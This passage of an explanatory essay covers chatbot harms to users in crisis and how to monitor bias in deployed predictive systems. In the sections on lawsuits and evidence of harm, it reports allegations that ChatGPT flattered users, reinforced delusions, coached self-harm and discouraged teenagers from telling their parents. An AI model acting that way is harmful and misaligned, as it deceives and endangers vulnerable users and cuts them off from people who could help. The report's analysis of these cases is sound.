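| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 42% | 50% and 97% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The estimates are also fragile, because even a small error rate can distort them when a condition is rare. If 1,500 of a million users are suicidal, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The estimated share would be 0.22% instead of 0.15%.

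The automated scores improved far more than the clinicians' ratings. The two comparisons use different older models, which could explain part of the gap. But OpenAI used the same written definitions of a good answer to train the model and to track its performance, so the automated scores may overstate its performance. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

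These numbers show that people in crisis use ChatGPT, as expected for any product with so many users. They don't measure whether using ChatGPT makes those people better or worse.

### Evidence of harm and benefit

An agreeable chatbot can suit most users and still harm a few. Someone who asks for comments on a business plan may see through the flattery or lose some money, but a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts may take agreement as confirmation. In such cases the designers have assumed that users can doubt a friendly answer, a kind of expertise that some users lack when they most need it.

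OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, describes the main trial, a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Voice conversations were associated with better well-being than text when people used them briefly, but with worse outcomes when people used them for a long time each day. Heavier users were also lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. However, the researchers assigned people to voice or text, not to an amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

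We also can't learn much about rare harms from a trial of this size. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent in a week, 1,000 participants would include one or two of them. Even if ChatGPT had helped or harmed those people enormously, the average outcome would barely change.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite earlier research in which confiding in a chatbot had emotional effects comparable to those of confiding in a person. A chatbot could therefore benefit somebody with no one else to talk to, though the Oxford medical trial gives reason to doubt that its advice would be good.

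Surveys mostly measure what people believe. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports for the Pew Research Center that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who seek social and mental health support than think they help. Views differ by age and race. Many respondents may never have used a chatbot this way.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages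 teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it.

Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states call these harms foreseeable and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing. Florida made similar claims in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

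OpenAI told the eight states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wants industry-wide rules. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards on suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate that version.

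Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found that the new version also has problems, failing in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Parents did not receive the alerts meant to warn them about a suicidal teenager, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). If Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* is right that a tiny team can't keep up with the disturbing messages, human review can't fill the gap either.

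### The limits of a designer's responsibility

Designers can't plan for users nobody could have expected, but they lose this excuse once they know who is using the system. OpenAI has known since October 2025 at the latest, when it published its own estimates, that some of its users are in crisis. This supports part of the states' case, but it doesn't establish that the company could have prevented a particular death or that it deceived anyone about its tests.

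Foreseeing a use also does not oblige a designer to support it. Sergot and colleagues could reasonably have told an advice centre not to rely on their program. If the centre had used it anyway, much of the responsibility would have been the centre's. This defence is weaker for OpenAI because it runs ChatGPT itself, can see how people use it and earns money from their subscriptions.

A statement of a system's limits also has to reach the people it should protect. The nationality program's disclaimer was in a computer science journal, where no applicant would have seen it. Users who cannot read the cash machine's written instructions could not read a written warning either.

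There is little direct evidence on whether warnings to chatbot users work. OpenAI gives no figures on whether its break reminders make people stop. Experience elsewhere isn't encouraging, since some British police investigators did not know that a face match was only a lead, despite training and guidance that said so. A person having a delusion is surely less likely than a detective to remember a general warning.

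Changing the chatbot's answers requires less of users than the reminders do. Clinicians' ratings suggest that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. This improvement is better supported than anything known about the reminders, but further improvement is still needed.

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it has a safe version for teenagers. This would protect some teenagers if OpenAI could identify them, but it would also take away help with schoolwork and lead some to switch to chatbots with fewer safeguards. Whether the restriction would do more good than harm depends on how often the teen version fails with actual teenagers, which a watchdog's tests can't measure.

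## How can these biases be found and corrected in a running system, and who must do it?

A watchdog can test a chatbot from outside, but only records of actual use show how often a system fails the people who rely on it. For the clinic's symptom checker, monitoring would have four steps:

1. Log each visitor's symptoms, age and other relevant details, the checker's advice, and the illness the visitor turned out to have.
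2. Compare the visitors with the people in the training and test data.
3. Calculate the errors separately for each group (disaggregated evaluation).
4. Decide in advance what change will raise an alarm, and who will investigate it.

The second step is easy because it needs no diagnoses. Only a tenth of the clinic's old test cases came from people aged fifty or over, compared with half of its visitors. From its first 100 visitors, the clinic could estimate the older share to within about 10 percentage points, which is more than precise enough to notice the mismatch. But to find out how good the advice is, the clinic needs many diagnoses.

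### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the checker gets 5% of cases wrong in one group and 10% in another. To detect a gap between error rates p₁ and p₂, with p̄ as their average, the clinic needs this many cases from each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5% (the significance level). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (the power). The last column of the table shows how many users must pass through before a group that makes up 2% of them has supplied enough cases:

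| Error rates | Cases needed from each group | Users needed, if the smaller group is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 76 | 3,800 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 21,750 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,160 | 408,000 |

With 1,000 visitors a week, the clinic would need about five months to collect 21,750 cases. If it learned the diagnosis of only one visitor in five, it would need two years.

The clinic can save some of that time, because by then it has thousands of cases from everyone else and knows their error rate precisely. It then needs only about 190 cases from the small group, which means seeing 9,500 visitors. Even so, a clinic that checks after a month and finds "no significant difference" has learned very little.

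### Alarms

A common alarm is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Say the clinic accepts an error rate of 10%. Each wrong answer adds 0.9 to a running total and each right answer subtracts 0.1, but the total never falls below zero. At an error rate of 10%, nine right answers cancel one wrong one. At 20%, the total rises by an average of 0.1 per case, so an alarm set at 10 would go off after about 100 cases.

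The alarm would also go off by chance about once in 1,100 cases when nothing had changed, which for this clinic means roughly once a week. An alarm set at 30 would do so only about once in 10,000 cases, but it would take about 300 cases to detect the same rise.

The clinic also has to choose what the alarm measures. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared three choices in simulations of a model that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. An alarm based on average performance can miss a change if results get worse for one group and better for another. Separate alarms for each group avoid this if the right groups have been chosen. The third alarm checked for any group whose predicted risks were too extreme, and it was consistently the most likely to detect a change. Checking groups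 can therefore also reveal a general decline in performance sooner. However, this third alarm may react to a small flaw that the model had from the start.

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If no group has a real problem and the tests are independent, someone who tests 20 groups at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" problem.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

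A lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of them repay. It doesn't know how many of the 400 it rejected would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects everyone from one neighbourhood, the lender's records won't show that these rejections were mistakes, and a new model trained on those records will have no example of anyone from there repaying a loan.

The lender can find out by approving some of the rejected applicants at random. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 32 of them repay, it can estimate that 80% of the rejected group would have repaid, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Each of the 40 counts for ten people, as in weighting clicks to correct for position. The other eight loans go bad, which costs the lender money and hurts the borrowers. The lender could limit the experiment to people just below the threshold, but then it would learn nothing about anyone with a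 lower score.

The decision can also change the outcome. A high interest rate may push a risky borrower into default, and a refusal may bankrupt a business that a loan would have saved. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose detecting this by assigning predictions at random and comparing what happens. If the outcome occurs at rates α₀ and α₁ under the two predictions, they estimate that each group needs at least

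N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

cases. If 10% of businesses fail with a loan and 15% without one, that is 336 businesses in each group. For 10% and 11%, it is about 7,200. These figures are optimistic, because with N cases a typical result only just reaches significance, and the test would miss a real effect about half the time. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 213, about half of the 435 needed for 80% power.

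Audits can recover outcomes that occurred but that nobody recorded. The clinic could phone 200 randomly chosen visitors whom the checker had told to stay at home. No audit can discover whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, since there was no loan. But even without outcomes, auditors can submit pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's sex and see whether the system treats them differently.

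### Alerts that prevent what they predict

A successful medical alert causes the opposite problem, because the outcome is recorded but the alert has changed it. Suppose 80 of 1,000 hospital patients would go into septic shock without early treatment. A model sends alerts for 100 patients, including 60 of the 80, and early treatment prevents shock in 40 of those 60.

| | True performance | What the records show |
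|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were right | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Cases of shock that the model caught | 60 of 80 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

When a model's alerts lead to treatment, the model looks less accurate the better that treatment works. In simulations reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, which was enough to distort the apparent share of cases caught by about 40% and the apparent share of correct alerts by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might abandon a good model.

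Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model is equally accurate for two groups, but doctors respond promptly to alerts for one and slowly for the other. Each group has 100 alerts, 60 of them for patients who would become cases without treatment. Treatment prevents 40 of those cases in the first group and 20 in the second. Only 20% of alerts will then be recorded as correct in the first group, compared with 40% in the second, so the model will seem to work better for the patients who got worse care.

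Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by adding back the cases that the alerts prevented:

true share of right alerts = observed share + prevented cases / alerts

In the example, this gives 20% + 40/100 = 60%. It is hard to know that the alerts prevented 40 cases. The hospital has to estimate the effect of treatment from other records, assuming that they include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes, and nobody can fully test that assumption.

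Judging the model only on patients whom doctors didn't treat is misleading, because doctors mostly treat people with high scores and the rest are unusually healthy. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a hospital can still learn from untreated patients by comparing those with the same score over time. Suppose 30% of untreated patients with a certain score used to fall ill, and now 45% do. The rise is a sign of trouble even if doctors have always picked out the sickest-looking patients for treatment, provided they still choose in the same way.

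The team tried this on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, and the alarm went off during the COVID-19 pandemic. The method works less well as doctors come to trust a model, because a hospital that treats every patient with a high score has none left untreated for comparison.

The cleanest solution is to withhold the alerts for randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this may endanger patients once the alerts have become part of normal care. The objection is strong for a system like TREWS, a sepsis model that research cited by Feng and colleagues found to reduce deaths in hospital. It is much weaker for a system like Epic's original sepsis model, which did no better than chance before staff suspected sepsis.

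### How retraining can make a model worse

When the world has changed since a model was trained, retraining the model often works. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compares an unchanged model with one retrained every week. The unchanged model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while the retrained model's fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model retrained every six months had an average AUC of 0.893 over six years, compared with 0.875 for an unchanged model. Retraining every three months did not improve on this.

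Both studies simulated the use of a model on past patients, so its predictions couldn't affect who was admitted. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) explains what can happen when predictions do affect admissions. Suppose a model gives patients high risk scores because they take a drug that leads to emergency admissions. Doctors see the scores and take patients off the drug, so fewer of them are admitted. A new model trained on the patients' original prescriptions and these better outcomes will rate the drug as fairly safe. If the hospital switches to the new model, doctors may start prescribing the drug again.

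The predictions can swing back and forth forever. Say some patients have a risk of 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The first model predicts 50%, so doctors treat these patients and the records show 10%. The second model predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating them, the risk returns to 50%, and the third model predicts 50% again.

A gentler response lets the predictions settle, but on a misleading number. Suppose doctors do more for patients with higher scores, so that

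new prediction = 0.5 − 0.5 × old prediction

Successive models then predict 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 31%, and settle at 33%. This is the correct risk for patients whose doctors have seen the 33% prediction and acted on it. A doctor who mistakes it for the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk by 17 percentage points.

Gower-Winter and Krempl cite research showing that false positives increase when people rely too heavily on a model and it later trains on the cases it has judged. For instance, a doctor might accept a false alarm and enter the diagnosis in the patient's file, and the next model then trains on it as a confirmed case.

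Liley and colleagues suggest three solutions. Developers can include the treatments in the model, keep a hold-out group of people for whom nobody calculates a score, or control which patients get the treatment. The second and third face the same ethical objection as withholding alerts.

### Choosing a remedy

Retraining is only one of the options once monitoring has found a problem:

| Remedy | Problem it can solve | Main limitation |
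|---|---|---|
| Local validation | A false belief about how well the system works here | Finds errors without removing any |
| New threshold | Too many false alerts or too many missed cases | Can't help if the scores don't separate the sick from the healthy |
| Retraining | Missing groups, or answers that have changed | Needs outcomes that the old model hasn't altered |
| Narrower stated use | Harm to people the system wasn't designed for | Those people need another service, and users may ignore the limit |
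| Withdrawal | Any harm the system does | Ends its benefits as well |

Local validation should usually come first, because it shows which of the other steps is worth trying. A new threshold is the quickest change. Separate thresholds for each group could even out their false positive rates, but this means treating people with the same score differently. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

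In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum made three suggestions for dealing with emergent bias. Designers should anticipate the likely settings of use and design for them. Where they can't, they should state the system's limits somewhere prominent, such as an opening screen. If bias emerges later, the people running the system should act on it, as the managers of the residency match did when they changed the program for couples. The third suggestion depends on somebody noticing the bias, which requires monitoring.

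### How often hospitals check

Most American hospitals say they check their predictive models. In a 2024 survey published by ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, 71% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated them for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored them once they were in use.

Only 57% of these hospitals had checked all or most of their models for bias, up from 44% a year earlier, and 58% had monitored all or most of them in use. A study of hospitals' 2023 answers, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, also found that 44% had checked for bias on their own data. ASTP/ONC's figure for the same year is much higher, at 73%, probably because it includes hospitals that had checked only a few models.

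Even the lower figures may be too favourable. About half of the hospitals responded, and usually the head of IT answered for the whole hospital. The survey also doesn't show how good the checks were. A hospital that compared 30 Black patients with 300 white ones could truthfully say it had evaluated the model for bias.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, under what *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the first law of its kind in the world. Employers who use such software to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it every year, and must publish a summary. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates

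impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

Under a rule of thumb that American regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The law itself sets no minimum.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for these audits for more than a year and found 116, from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The team found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

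Slightly over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the missing data could change the results. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass the screening, and another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 45/150 (30%) to 95/150 (63%), depending on how many of the 50 passed, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27.

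When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excluded Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. They may combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Some auditors used randomly generated scores. Selection rates don't show whether the software picks the right people, since a program that chose at random would have nearly perfect impact ratios.

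The city has done little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. City officials examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

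### Who must act, and from when?

The developer and the organisation that uses the system must both take part in monitoring it. A hospital knows who its patients are and what happens to them, but usually can't retrain a model it has bought. The developer can retrain the model and knows whose records it was trained on, but may never find out what happened to the hospital's patients.

The EU's AI Act divides this work between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Developers must train and test these systems on data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and that takes account of the setting where people will use it. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its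 future inputs. Developers must also collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and tell the developer about risks they find.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade federation for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, such as medical devices. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the first date. A hiring program that disadvantages a group in 2026 may still break existing laws against discrimination, but the AI Act doesn't yet require its developer to look for the problem.

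The United States has no comparable federal law. Manufacturers of medical devices, including software that legally counts as a device, must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries their product may have caused. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can also approve a plan for future changes along with the device, which lets a developer retrain a model within agreed limits without applying again. But injury reports are a poor way to find bias, because one missed melanoma on dark skin looks like an ordinary error until somebody counts such cases by skin type.

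States have added their own rules. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers there must give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and must not use it in a discriminatory way.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed in this duty because it had never made sure, itself or through independent testing, that its live face recognition software wasn't biased by race or sex. Under this ruling, a force can't rely on the supplier's assurance alone. The duty concerns what an authority has considered and doesn't set a maximum error rate, and it doesn't cover most private companies.

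The Home Office plans a more specific law on police face recognition. According to its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, forces will have to use technology that has passed rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog will help write a legal code of practice, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement gives no date for the law, but it says that in 2027 forces will be able to start using the replacement algorithm to search police photographs.

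### The cost of checking

If a clinician needs ten minutes to establish the right answer in one case, reviewing the 870 cases needed to compare two groups takes 145 hours. A large hospital can spare that time more easily than a small one. The study of 2023 data found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to check their models, and it warned of a "growing digital divide", according to Healthcare Dive. Small hospitals also have fewer patients, so they take longer to collect the same evidence.

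Strict rules could therefore lead a small hospital to give up a model that was helping its patients, but with weak rules the hospital could be using a model that nobody has tested on people like them. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), in an advisory on AI in heart and stroke care, call for checks in proportion to the risk. That seems sensible, since a model that schedules appointments usually does less harm when it fails than one that detects strokes.

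A hundred small hospitals could also pool their results and find a gap in weeks that would take any one of them years to detect. But pooled data can hide a failure at a single hospital, just as New York's pooled audits can hide a failure at a single employer. Each hospital would therefore still need to compare its own patients with the group's, which costs less than the rest of monitoring.

### Collecting sensitive data

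To report errors by race, an organisation has to know people's race. Some people don't want an employer or a police force to have this information, because it could leak or because the organisation could use it to discriminate. But a model can still discriminate without it, by picking up differences between groups from addresses or schools, so refusing to record race mainly prevents anyone from measuring the discrimination.

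European law restricts the processing of data on ethnicity and health. The AI Act made an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus has extended the legal basis for such checks, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This removes one excuse for not checking, but people can still decline to state their ethnicity.

Some organisations guess people's race from their names and addresses instead. Wrong guesses make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the true error rates are 5% and 10% in two groups of equal size, and the guesses put a fifth of each group in the other one. The measured rates will be 6% and 9%, and the number of cases needed from each group to detect the gap will rise from 435 to about 1,200.

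A better arrangement is to ask people directly, explain why, and have a separate body keep the answers and publish only totals for each group. The organisation making the decisions then never sees an individual's answer. Some people will decline, and if they differ from those who answer, the results will be off by an unknown amount. Calculating the highest and lowest possible ratios, as Gerchick and colleagues do, at least shows how large the error could be.
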